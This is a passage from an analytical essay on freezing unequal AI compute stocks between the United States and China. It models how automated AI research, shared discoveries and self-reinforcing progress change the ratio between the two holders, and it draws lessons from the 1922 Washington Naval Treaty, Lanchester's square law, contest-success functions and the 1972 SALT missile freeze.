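| 25% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 16 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 68 | 11 | 6.2 |

While people still do most of the tasks, their work limits the pace of research, and a tenfold lead in compute gives little advantage. If progress is proportional to research output, the exponent of 0.3 fits a stage at which AI can do about 70 per cent of tasks. Beyond that stage, the larger holder's advantage grows quickly. Rates of progress that were nearly equal at the start of a freeze could therefore become less equal as the models improved, even if no one's chip stock changed. For comparison, Anthropic reports that in August 2026 its models did 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. That measure differs from Tadepalli's α, and the inputs in the table are only illustrative.

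### How sharing restores equality

Discoveries also spread, so the smaller holder can learn from its rival. Let φ be the share of the difference in progress that it makes up this way. At φ = 0 it relies on its own research, and at φ = 1 both improve equally fast. With the exponent of 0.3, the ratio after three years is 52 if φ is 0, 23 if φ is 0.5, 12 if φ is 0.9 and 10 if φ is 1. Any constant value below 1 slows the ratio's growth but doesn't stop it.

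Leaks can stop the ratio from growing even if they arrive late. If every discovery reached the smaller holder after a year, the ratio would rise from 10 to 17 to 30, as in the table, and then stay at 30. The smaller holder would do its own research for two years, after which it would do better to copy. To keep the ratio growing, the larger holder would therefore have to keep its discoveries secret for longer and longer.

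*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much rivals share now. It lists 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. DeepSeek had developed five of them, and the other twelve came from elsewhere. DeepSeek's own share is probably overstated, because developers tend to cite their own work. But these are published methods, and the largest American companies have become more secretive.

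### Does discovery need many chips?

Barnett, who works at MIRI, compiled the list to find out how much compute it takes to discover a better algorithm. He went through the technical reports on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were based on, and found 36 pre-training innovations. For each one, he looked up the original research and added up the operations used in its experiments. He also estimated the speed of the hardware, since some methods need many chips at once, even if only briefly.

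Many of the discoveries took little compute. The experiments in the original paper on the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on machines with eight chips each. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Barnett estimates that researchers could still have made about half of the innovations with no more than the compute that trained GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably leave rival states with enough hardware to make such progress.

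Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations required rose 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware rose 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. China's stock, equal to 2 million H100s, could support 2,000 such projects at once. By this measure, a freeze at today's levels would leave China with enough hardware for any typical innovation.

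But Barnett's method shows what a successful project needed and gives little information about how many projects failed. Failures matter because a holder with seven times the chips can try seven times as many ideas. METR interviewed contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder. Barnett also leaves out later tests at larger scale, innovations that companies kept secret, and everything after pre-training. But researchers who were short of compute would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ones sooner, so the historical figures may exaggerate what discovery requires.

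In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an essay for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) draws a less reassuring conclusion from the study of frozen compute that he ran with Sanderson and others. He attributes perhaps 99 per cent of all past efficiency gains to algorithms that work best in large training runs, and argues that developers needed large amounts of compute to find and test them. His main example is the Transformer. But according to Barnett's figures, its inventors needed very little compute by today's standards, even though it turned out to help most in runs far larger than theirs.

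Josephson replies to a similar objection that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to show how a method will behave in larger runs but more than most outsiders have. This is a good reason to expect universities and small companies to fall behind, but a weaker reason to expect the same of a state with 2 million chips, unless those chips are scattered among users who will not lend them to researchers.

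DeepSeek-V3 is a test case for progress on limited hardware. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under American export rules. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100. DeepSeek saved most of the difference through better algorithms, including a more economical form of attention and calculations at lower numerical precision. The comparison leaves out the compute DeepSeek used to develop these methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest, and that the ratios were similar at Chinese companies. If DeepSeek followed the same pattern, its total research compute was about ten times that of the final run.

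Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on wages and research compute at AI companies to study whether clever researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. They got opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour replaces compute easily, so a large number of AI researchers could speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. In the second, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, labour and compute are strong complements, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more chips. The data are too limited to show which model is right.

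A freeze would change what the second model implies, because experiments can stop growing if training runs do. A holder with a tenth of its rival's chips, whose largest run is also a tenth the size, needs experiments only a tenth as large, so it can run just as many. The two holders could then improve at the same rate without sharing anything, each with algorithms suited to its own runs. The larger holder gets the most from its chips if the first model is right, because its extra AI copies can then do research that would otherwise need experiments.

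### When progress feeds on itself

Better algorithms let a holder run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can find still better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that this loop could outrun the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Whether it does also determines what happens to the ratio between two unequal holders. Suppose AI does all the research, and write

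growth rate of A = constant × (A × C)^0.3 / A^β

where A × C is the research labour that the chips supply and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The return to research, r, is 0.3 / β. When r is 1, the two powers of A cancel, and each holder improves at a constant rate that depends only on its chips. That is the case of 3x against 1.73x. When r is below 1, progress slows down on both sides, and when r is above 1 it accelerates. The table starts from a ratio of 10 and the same initial growth rates, and assumes no sharing.

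| Return to research | Ratio after three years | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26 | slowly approaches 100 |
| 1 | 52 | grows 1.73-fold every year |
| 1.5 | 90 | grows faster and faster |

The ratio widens in all three cases. Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could turn a tenfold lead into a 26-fold lead in three years if AI did all the research and the chip holders kept their results to themselves.

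Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that full automation would speed up progress tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way. But the estimates come from years when compute was growing fast, and some of the progress credited to research may have come from the extra chips. If so, r would be lower under a freeze.

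Tadepalli separates two returns that both have to exceed 1. AI has to keep learning to do more research tasks, or the tasks still done by people will slow the research. It also has to need less compute to run, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread too thinly over the tasks it has learned. His central estimate is 3.45 for the first return but only 1.07 for the second, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for the second. A self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress, which also determines the length of the time lag.

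*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, finds that the loop probably does not sustain itself today. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds about 6.5 points. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort grew about equally fast in the past, which makes the return to research 1. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research productivity by 1 / 6.5, or 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. That works out at 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

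The calculation averages over two years, during which the gain per point was probably rising. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) says it cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Chan and colleagues believe newer systems are approaching the threshold.

Direct tests have been less impressive so far. METR gave six models budgets of up to $10,000 to speed up an already highly optimised version of the NanoGPT contest's training program, and the models made only small contributions. Human contributors had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent improvement. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that frontier models reliably handle well-defined tasks from its own research but fail at the more open-ended parts.

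Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI systems that do research to robots that can pick only the apples within their reach. If this comparison is right, a chip holder that runs ten times as many copies of a model finds the easier improvements sooner, but a rival with equally capable models finds them too. The extra copies give a lasting advantage only if they help to build a more capable model that can find harder improvements.

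The relevant compute ratio is between the chips each side uses for research, which may differ greatly from the ratio between their total stocks. If America used a seventh of its 14 million chips for AI research and China used all of its 2 million, the two would have the same research compute. Either side could also quickly change how it uses its chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months. Counting its chips would not have revealed this change.

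## The Washington Naval Treaty and the Japanese demand for seventy per cent

Governments have frozen unequal forces before, in the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922. Five naval powers had met in Washington the previous November to stop a race in capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers by which navies then measured their strength. The treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. Japan's limit was 60 per cent of the American one. Japanese naval planners had insisted on 70 per cent, and many of them never accepted the lower figure.

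### How existing fleets became a ratio

*The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer 1994), a collection of essays by historians, describes how Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the conference by offering to stop building capital ships and to scrap some if the other powers did the same. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, ninety days of negotiation followed, in which diplomats reduced the admirals to technical advisers.

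Hughes took existing strength as the basis for the ratio, so the negotiators had to agree on which ships to count. The Americans counted unfinished ships in proportion to how much of the work was done. Japanese experts wanted to count only finished ships, which would have put Japan closer to 70 per cent. Japan also refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had listed as unfinished. It kept the ship, and the Americans and British got extra ships to preserve the ratio. Negotiators of a compute freeze would have the same kind of argument about uninstalled chips.

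The treaty limited each new ship to 35,000 tons, so the tonnage totals allowed the United States 15 ships of the largest size and Japan 9. At 70 per cent of the American total, Japan would have had 367,500 tons, enough for ten and a half such ships, or one and a half more than the treaty allowed.

Japan's Navy Minister, Kato Tomosaburo, had reason to want a freeze because he expected a continued race to ruin Japan financially. His navy planned to build a fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, but he admitted to a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan could not compete with the United States. By 1921 the Americans had seven battleships and six battle cruisers under construction. A Chinese government that expected its share of the world's chips to shrink would have a similar reason to accept an unequal freeze.

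### Why 60 per cent was too little

The demand for 70 per cent predated the conference. Sadao Asada, in his chapter on the Japanese navy in Goldstein and Maurer's book, traces it to a defence policy of 1907. The planners assumed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defending fleet. If America had 10 ships, its margin would be 67 per cent over 6 Japanese ships but only 43 per cent over 7, which was too small for an attack. Japan therefore needed more than two-thirds of America's strength, and 70 per cent was just above that. The navy described this ratio as "a strength insufficient to attack and adequate for defense".

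American and Japanese planners seemed to agree on how large an advantage the American navy would need. In October 1920 Japan obtained a confidential American plan for an offensive across the Pacific. From this and other intelligence, its Naval General Staff concluded that the American navy wanted a superiority of at least three to two before it would sail to the western Pacific and blockade Japan. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief naval expert in the Japanese delegation, thought this agreement natural, since both sides' planners started from the same premises. It also kept the two governments from agreeing on a ratio, because both believed that the outcome of a war would change somewhere between a Japanese fleet 60 per cent the size of the American one and a fleet 70 per cent its size, and each wanted the ratio that would let it win.

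Japan planned to capture the American base on Luzon in the Philippines, wait for the American fleet to come to the rescue, and destroy that fleet in one great battle. The model was Tsushima, where Japan had annihilated a Russian fleet in 1905. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Akiyama Saneyuki and Japanese Naval Doctrine* credits much of Japanese naval thought to three instructors at the Naval Staff College in Tokyo, who adapted their principles to Japan's geography and its battles against Russia.

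### Lanchester's square law

A simple model of combat helps to explain why a ship and a half could seem so important. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, devised it during the First World War, as did M. Osipov in Russia. Suppose fleets of A and B ships fire at each other, and each ship disables enemy ships at a steady rate, a for the first fleet and b for the second. Then

dA/dt = −b × B

dB/dt = −a × A

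Each fleet's losses depend on how many enemy ships are still firing. The larger fleet therefore loses ships more slowly, and its advantage grows as the battle goes on. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that

a × A² − b × B²

stays constant throughout the battle. This is the square law: a fleet's fighting strength is proportional to the quality of its gunnery and to the square of its numbers. If gunnery is equal and the battle continues until the smaller fleet is gone, the larger one has √(A² − B²) ships left. Ten ships against six leaves √(100 − 36), or 8. Ten against seven leaves √51, or about 7.1.

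| Larger fleet | Smaller fleet | Difference | Survivors | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 80% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 7.1 | 71% |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 80% |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 14.3 | 71% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 60% |

In this model, doubling both fleets doubles the difference in ships but leaves the surviving share unchanged. If the difference stays at four ships while the fleets grow, the larger fleet's advantage shrinks. Equal improvements in gunnery don't change the surviving share either. If every ship fires twice as effectively, the battle takes half as long and ends with the same number of survivors.

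Under the square law, a one-sided improvement in gunnery makes up for less of a shortfall in ships than the same improvement in efficiency would for a shortfall in chips. A fleet of 7 needs gunnery about twice as good as its enemy's to match a fleet of 10, because (10/7)² is 2.04, and a fleet of 6 needs gunnery 2.8 times as good. A holder with a tenth of its rival's chips can match it with ten times the efficiency, but would need a hundred times if the square law applied to computing.

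The law assumes that every ship can fire at any enemy ship and that damage accumulates gradually. If ships instead fight one against one, the larger fleet is left with only the difference in numbers, which is 4 ships against an enemy of 6 and 3 against an enemy of 7. Analysts of modern battles often use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise, which leaves 6.6 and 5.6 ships respectively. With any of these exponents, the share of the larger fleet that survives depends only on the ratio of the fleet sizes.

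In all these versions, the fleet of 7 loses to the fleet of 10. Seventy per cent could be enough for Japan only if America's ten ships did not all reach the battle together and in good condition.

### Distance and the ban on new bases

Japan planned to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, then fight it near Japan, a strategy the military historian Jonathan Bailey calls "interception and attrition." The strategy relied on the crossing to strain ships and crews, and on the Americans lacking a well-equipped base nearby, without which they could not easily repair or supply them.

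Suppose the American fleet loses a third of its strength in the crossing and arrives as the equivalent of 6.7 ships. It would beat 6 Japanese ships with 2.9 left, but lose to 7, leaving Japan with 2.1. The planners' 50 per cent margin implies a loss of one-third, since a fleet 50 per cent larger than the defender's would then arrive equal to it.

Splitting the American fleet would have a similar effect. If Japan could fight two groups of five ships one after the other, its seven ships would have a strength of 49 against 25 + 25 = 50, almost an even fight. With six ships, Japan would have a strength of 36, and about 3.7 American ships would survive.

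A Japanese fleet 60 per cent the size of the American one might therefore be too small or more than large enough near Japan, depending on how much of the American fleet could get there. Kato Tomosaburo thought American bases in the Philippines and Guam mattered more than the exact ratio, and he accepted 60 per cent in return for a promise to leave fortifications there as they were. The treaty also barred Britain and Japan from building new bases or improving existing ones on many of their Pacific islands.

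On invented but plausible figures, this was a good bargain for Japan. With strong forward bases, an American fleet of 10 ships might lose only a tenth of its strength crossing the Pacific. The remaining 9 ships would beat 7 Japanese ships and have 5.7 left. Without those bases, the fleet might lose 45 per cent of its strength, and the remaining 5.5 ships would lose to 6 Japanese ships. Japan would therefore be safer with 60 per cent of American strength and no new American bases than with 70 per cent and several new bases. Asada judges that the treaty made an offensive war across the Pacific strategically infeasible for either navy.

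Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji believed that Japan, as a sovereign nation, was entitled to parity, so 70 per cent was already a concession. When Japan accepted 60 per cent, he reportedly shouted with tears in his eyes that his war with America had begun. The Navy Minister overruled him but died in August 1923. By then Kato Kanji had become vice-chief of the Naval General Staff, and a new defence policy treated war with America as inevitable.

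*Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) reports that the Japanese navy asked for a drastic revision of the limits in 1934 and that Japan left the system in late 1936. According to Bailey, the navy's war plans became more offensive and moved the decisive battle further and further east, although the force ratios behind them had been set for a defensive strategy and had scarcely changed. A battle further from Japan would have shortened the Americans' crossing and made the Japanese sail further, so the same 60 or 70 per cent would have been worth less.

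### Contests decided by ratios and by differences

Lanchester's model makes the ratio decisive by assumption. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two formulas that cover contests of many kinds, including battles, lawsuits and election campaigns. C₁ and C₂ are the resources that each side commits, and p₁ is the first side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize. In the ratio form,

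p₁ = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

and in the difference form,

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp[k × (C₂ − C₁)])

The constants m and k determine how strongly an advantage in resources affects the result. The table applies both formulas to forces of 10 and 1 with m = 1 and k = 0.1, and then triples both forces twice.

| Stronger side | Weaker side | Stronger side's chance, ratio form | Stronger side's chance, difference form |
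|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.9997 |

When a shared efficiency multiplier triples twice and neither side buys more chips, the weaker side's chance stays the same if the ratio form is right, but falls from 29 per cent to 0.03 per cent if the difference form is right.

This result depends on k staying constant while effective compute grows. If the resources needed to make a difference also triple, perhaps because there are three times as many systems to defend, k falls to a third and the chance stays at 0.71. Anyone who argues that the growing absolute gap is dangerous therefore has to identify something in the contest that does not grow with it.

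Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to apply to battles under nearly ideal conditions, on an open battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons never lose effectiveness. The difference form fits better where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor, or the winner gets tired or distracted. Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to even the smallest opposing force. Under the difference form with k = 0.1, a side that commits nothing has a 27 per cent chance of winning against a force of 10, but only about a 0.01 per cent chance against a force of 90.

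He also argues that only the difference form can explain why rivals sometimes remain at peace. Under the ratio form, if both sides commit nothing, either can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 100 per cent with the smallest effort, so one of them will. Under the difference form, the first unit of effort raises that chance by only k/4. With k = 0.04 and a prize worth 100 units of effort, the expected gain from the first unit equals the effort spent, so neither side benefits from arming. If better algorithms then triple what each unit of effort achieves, the expected gain is three times the effort spent. Shared progress could therefore make an agreement more tempting to break, even between equals.

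Lanchester's law is an extreme case of the ratio form, in which m grows without limit and the larger force becomes certain to win, however small its advantage. The Japanese argument about 60 and 70 per cent also depends on a large m. Suppose again that the American fleet arrives with the strength of 6.7 ships. With m = 1, its chance of winning is 53 per cent against 6 ships and 49 per cent against 7, a difference hardly large enough to justify breaking up a conference. With m = 20, its chance is 89 per cent against 6 ships and 27 per cent against 7.

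Later research by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya helps to decide which formula suits a given contest. Their *Contest Functions* shows that multiplying both efforts by the same number leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged under the ratio form, while adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged under the difference form. Adding 20 to forces of 10 and 1 keeps the stronger side's chance at 0.71 under the difference form but cuts it from 0.91 to 0.59 under the ratio form.

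Either form can arise from luck. Certain kinds of randomness lead to the difference form if a side's performance is its effort plus a random amount, and to the ratio form if it is effort times a random factor. A random amount that matters when the forces are 10 and 1 is trivial when they are 90 and 9, but a random factor matters equally at any size. Which form suits compute therefore depends on whether uncertainty grows along with the models. A contest between two AI systems that can each be thrown off by an unusual problem may always involve a lot of luck.

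In Hirshleifer's second formula, the chance of winning depends on the difference in capability. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, the chance depends on the ratio of compute, as in the ratio form, because the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. The Elo ratings of board-game programs are an example. Three-to-one odds from ten times the compute correspond to an exponent of 0.48 in the ratio form.

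Research contests can also produce the ratio form. In one model that Jia and colleagues describe, firms pay for separate experiments and the best resulting idea wins. If every experiment is equally likely to succeed, a firm that runs ten times as many as its rival has a ten-in-eleven chance of winning, the same as a holder with ten times as many AI copies searching for software flaws.

Another version allows for a draw:

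p₁ = C₁ / (s + C₁ + C₂)

The constant s represents the chance that nobody wins and is treated like a third competitor's effort. With s = 10 and forces of 10 and 1, the stronger side wins 48 per cent of the time, the weaker side 5 per cent, and nobody 48 per cent. If both forces triple twice, these figures become 83, 8 and 9 per cent. The stronger side is still ten times as likely to win as the weaker one, but its lead has grown from 43 percentage points to 74. This applies to a patent race, for example, because both firms may fail. If a breakthrough currently looks out of reach for both sides, shared progress could therefore make a fixed ratio matter more without changing the odds between the rivals.

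### From battleships to chips

Battleships fought each other directly, while chips have to produce something first, such as a model, a piece of research, a weapon design or a fleet of AI copies. We can't use Lanchester's exponents to predict how a 7 to 1 lead in chips will translate into a lead in whatever the two sides eventually compete with. That lead may be much smaller than 7 to 1, because people, data, factories and armies also matter, or larger, if an advantage in research builds on itself.

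Compute is more like the industry behind the fleets than the fleets themselves, and the two Katos disagreed about how that industry should affect the ratio. Kato Tomosaburo thought that armaments were useless without industrial and commercial strength to support them, so Japan should accept a fleet that suited its means. Kato Kanji concluded from the First World War that the United States could quickly turn its wealth into warships once fighting began. A peacetime ratio of ships therefore understated American power, and Japan needed more ships at the start to compensate. His objection would also apply to a freeze on chip stocks that left chip factories in place, because the ratio of installed chips would not show that the side with the better factories could break out of the agreement faster.

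Distance also protects a defender less in AI than it did at sea. The Pacific reduced the force America could bring against Japan, but a model running in Tennessee can attack a computer in Shanghai almost as easily as one next door. A defender still has local advantages, such as knowing its own software or being able to disconnect a network. The larger holder may also be using most of its chips to serve paying customers. Such advantages could protect a holder with a seventh of the chips in one kind of contest but leave it helpless in another.

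The Japanese navy based its demand for 70 per cent on a particular enemy, a stretch of ocean and a rule about how much stronger an attacker had to be, and it had tested its conclusion in war games and manoeuvres. A government negotiating a chip ratio today would need an equivalent rule for each kind of contest it feared, and it could not derive those rules from battleship ratios.

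## The 1972 missile freeze and the spread of multiple warheads

Fifty years after the Washington treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union froze another pair of unequal forces, while multiple warheads were increasing the number of targets each missile could hit. In May 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and the Interim Agreement, which stopped both sides from adding launchers for long-range missiles (silos on land and tubes on submarines) for five years. The Interim Agreement left the Soviet Union with about 40 per cent more launchers than the United States and set no limit on how many warheads a missile could carry.

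### What the agreement counted

The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits on land as 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Neither number appears in the Federation of American Scientists' text of the treaty, *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), which bars both parties from starting new fixed launchers after 1 July 1972 but lets them finish those under construction. The Soviet figure was an estimate, according to the commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Interim Agreement* (2021).

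A protocol sets limits for submarine launchers. The United States had 656 and could go up to 710, while the Soviet Union had 740 and could go up to 950. Every launcher above the starting level had to replace an older one, so the totals could not grow. If both sides had used the whole allowance and retired only land-based launchers, the United States would have had 1,000 on land and 710 at sea, and the Soviet Union 1,408 and 950. The totals would still have been 1,710 and 2,358, a ratio of 1.4 to 1 in the Soviet Union's favour. *SALT II*, the Pentagon's official history from the OSD Historical Office, gives the American limit at sea as 744. This must be a mistake, because the United States had only 54 older ICBMs to replace.

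The agreement did not cover bombers, of which the United States had many more, or the missile submarines of America's allies. The Soviet delegation declared that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 submarines with 800 launchers, and that the Soviet Union would match any increase by the allies. The Americans rejected this claim. A freeze on American and Chinese chips would raise the same question of whether to count chips in allied countries.

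The Nixon administration accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union partly because it expected the Soviet lead to be larger without a freeze. American missile numbers had not grown since 1967. The Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1* reports that Soviet ICBMs increased by about 200 a year during the talks, from around 1,000 to around 1,500. Five more years at that rate would have given the Soviet Union 2.5 times as many ICBMs as the United States, up from 1.5 times as many. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of talking points for the agreement, projected that without a freeze the Soviet Union would have 80 to 85 modern submarines in five years, compared with the 62 that the protocol allowed.

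Such forecasts were easy to inflate. The talking points assumed eight or nine new submarines a year, but the CIA later put the rate at about six. The notes also include the caveat that the Soviet Union may not have meant to build more missiles anyway. An analysis in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) points out that the argument also leaves out the levels at which the talks began, when the two sides had about the same number of ICBMs.

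### Warheads per missile

The other reason the United States accepted fewer launchers was that its missiles could hit more targets. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) releases several warheads in turn, each aimed at a different target. The United States deployed its first MIRVs in 1970. The Minuteman III, an ICBM, carried three warheads, and the submarine-launched Poseidon carried about ten. Soviet MIRVs followed in 1974 and 1975, according to the CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976). Some older missiles scattered several warheads around a single target, and the CIA counts each such group of warheads as one weapon.

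A country's warhead total is its number of launchers times the average number of warheads on each, just as effective compute is physical compute times an efficiency multiplier. A late-1960s American paper in the National Security Archive projected that MIRVs would raise the US total from about 4,000 warheads to 8,000 by 1976, an increase that required no new launchers.

The United States deployed multiple warheads (MIRVs) before the Soviet Union did. According to the Pentagon history, it had about 350 Minuteman missiles and 320 Poseidons with MIRVs in the spring of 1973. Each of these Minuteman missiles carried three warheads and each Poseidon carried ten. Counting one warhead for each of the other missiles in service, the United States had about 5,200 missile warheads. The Soviet Union had no MIRVs yet, so it had at most one warhead for each of its 2,358 launchers. It had 1.4 times as many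 launchers as the United States, which had about 2.2 times as many warheads.

If both sides had later put the same number of warheads on every missile, the warhead ratio would have returned to 1.4 to 1 in the Soviet Union's favour. American planners feared an even larger Soviet lead, because Soviet missiles were bigger. A missile's throw-weight is the weight it can send towards its targets, including warheads, decoys and the vehicle that releases them. In a paper written in the late 1970s, Friel (2012) estimated the throw-weight of the main Soviet missiles at 7,000 pounds for the smaller type and 15,000 to 20,000 pounds for the larger. These figures were three and a half to ten times Minuteman's throw-weight, which must therefore have been about 2,000 pounds. With warheads as light as the Minuteman III's, the smaller Soviet missile could have carried about ten and the larger one 22 to 30.

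In practice the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried at most ten warheads, which were much more powerful. Even so, the 308 Soviet launchers for missiles of that size, about an eighth of all Soviet launchers, could hold 3,080 warheads, almost three for every American silo. Multiple warheads helped the side with larger missiles more, just as a scale-dependent algorithm helps the side with larger training runs more.

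The agreement tried to contain this by forbidding the conversion of launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. But the two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant, and they allowed silo dimensions to grow by 10 to 15 per cent. A silo 15 per cent wider and deeper has 52 per cent more volume. Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation until 1974, pointed out that the volume of a missile that fits a given silo could vary by a factor of two or three, and the throw-weight of a missile of given volume by another factor of two. As a result, according to his January 1976 article, reprinted in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), the Soviet Union was replacing its light SS-11s with SS-19s, which had three times the throw-weight of a Minuteman III.

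| Date and coverage | American launchers | Soviet launchers | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Throw-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–73, missiles only | 1,710 | 2,358 | about 5,200 | at most 2,358 | Soviet lead of about 3 to 1 |
| Late 1970s, with bombers | over 2,000 | over 2,500 | over 10,000 | over 5,000 | roughly equal (in 1976) |
| Nitze's forecast under equal ceilings, with bombers | 2,400 | 2,400 | no figure | no figure | Soviet lead of at least 2 to 1 |

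The first throw-weight figure combines the Soviet Union's 1.4-to-1 lead in number of missiles with Nitze's statement that the average Soviet missile had more than double the throw-weight of the average American one. Most of the change in the second row is due to bombers. On missiles alone, the Soviet Union still had a wide lead in 1976.

As Soviet MIRVs arrived, the American lead in warheads stayed near 2 to 1 while the difference grew from roughly 2,900 to 5,000. The comparison is inexact because the earlier count leaves out bombers, but an official who watched the difference would have seen a growing American advantage that the ratio did not show.

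Neither count allows for accuracy. The CIA measured a missile force's ability to destroy silos with what it called the K factor, which for most warheads is

K = Y^(2/3) / c²

where Y is the explosive yield in megatons and c is the radius, in nautical miles, within which half the warheads are expected to fall. Halving the miss distance quadruples K. A bigger warhead would need eight times the yield to do the same. In 1976 the United States led on this measure and in warheads, while the Soviet Union led in delivery vehicles, missile throw-weight and the area its weapons could devastate. The Soviet lead in throw-weight was expected to matter more once Soviet guidance improved, because large missiles would then carry many warheads that could each destroy a silo.

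### Equal levels of what?

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured strong defence budgets, objected to the unequal launcher limits. In September 1972, he attached an amendment to Congress's approval of the agreement that asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces below the Soviet level. *The Aftermath of SALT* reports that the administration supported the amendment. Since a treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, negotiators had to take Jackson's demand seriously.

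Equality was hard to define. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked his colleagues in 1973 whether they meant equality in first strikes, in second strikes, in numbers of launchers and warheads, or in the ability to destroy the other society. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted equal numbers of launchers, even at the higher Soviet level of about 2,500. Kissinger was willing to trade launchers for warheads, and in August 1974 he asked Defense Secretary James Schlesinger about offering the Soviet Union more launchers in return for an American lead in missiles with MIRVs. Schlesinger dismissed the idea because he thought extra warheads were of little use on missiles that lacked the accuracy and throw-weight to destroy silos.

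Some of this concern was about how the balance looked. Nitze wrote in *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism* that the delegation had aimed first for equality in both reality and appearance. By 1976 he thought it had secured neither. He argued that a nuclear balance should be judged by what each side would have left after a war had begun. His former adviser T. K. Jones modelled an exchange in which the Soviet Union attacked American forces and the United States fired back at Soviet forces. The article charts the surviving throw-weight both as a ratio and as an absolute difference. The two sides' throw-weight before an attack had been equal in about 1968, but the United States would still have had more left after an exchange until 1973. From 1976, the Soviet Union could improve its ratio by attacking first.

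MIRVs could have this effect even between equals. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and each pair has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Attacker's warheads left | Victim's warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 550 |
| 3 | 667 | about 1,000 | 300 |
| 10 | 200 | 8,000 | 1,000 |

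With one warhead per missile, the attacker can hit only 500 silos and uses all its missiles doing so. With ten, it destroys nine-tenths of its rival's missiles and keeps four-fifths of its own. In every row, the two sides have equal forces before the attack. Multiplying both stocks by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged, but it can change how much damage one side can do to the other.

Many American officials thought such calculations exaggerated the danger. The Joint Chiefs considered a successful strike on Minuteman extremely difficult, if not impossible. Richard Garwin, a physicist who testified alongside Nitze in April 1976, proposed planting steel rods around each silo so that incoming warheads would break up on them before exploding. He estimated that the steel would cost $60,000 a silo.

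### Enough to retaliate

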